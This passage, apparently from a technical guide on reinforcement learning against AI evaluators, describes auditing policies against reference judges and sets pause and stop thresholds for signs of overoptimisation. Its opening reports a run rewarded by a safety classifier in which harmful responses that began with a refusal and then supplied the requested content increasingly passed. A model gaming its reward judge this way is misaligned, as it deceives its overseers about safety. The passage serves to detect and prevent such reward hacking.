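Lee and colleagues also show why one AI anchor is not enough. In a run rewarded by WildGuard, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% according to one reference judge, but did not change according to another. Many of the disputed responses began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

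During training, each audit should compare the current policy's responses with the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. If quality has a variance of 1 and label noise a variance of 0.5, 200 such pairs are enough to estimate the true gain to within about a quarter of a point, with 95% confidence. An audit every one or two nats is a sensible starting point. The spacing between audits and all the thresholds in this procedure are matters of judgement, not established findings.

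| What to log | Reading that should pause or stop the run |
|---|---|
| True gain on the anchors | Stop if it is clearly below an earlier audit, or if the fused score rises for two audits while the anchors do not |
| Gap between the gain in fused score and the gain on the anchor | Pause if it is more than twice the expected bias |
| Bias of each evaluator | Pause if any is more than twice its expected value |
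| Negative weights after an update | Stop before training on them |
| Effective number, from uncentred errors | Pause if it falls below 1.2 |
| Faults in the top-scoring 1% | Stop if one fault appears in more than a tenth of them and is becoming more common |
| Agreement between the anchors | Pause if they disagree about whether quality has risen |

The effective number of evaluators should be calculated from uncentred errors, because a shared bias does not change the covariances. Four evaluators with error variances of 1 and correlations of 0.4 have an effective number of 1.8. If training makes all four overrate responses by 1.6 points, the effective number drops to 1.1 when calculated from uncentred errors, but stays at 1.8 when calculated from centred ones.

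The developer should collect more labels before resuming a paused run. If those labels confirm a shared error, the developer should discard the affected checkpoints and add an evaluator or check that detects the error. The procedure should then be repeated from the reference policy, because Wolf and colleagues found that policies often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.
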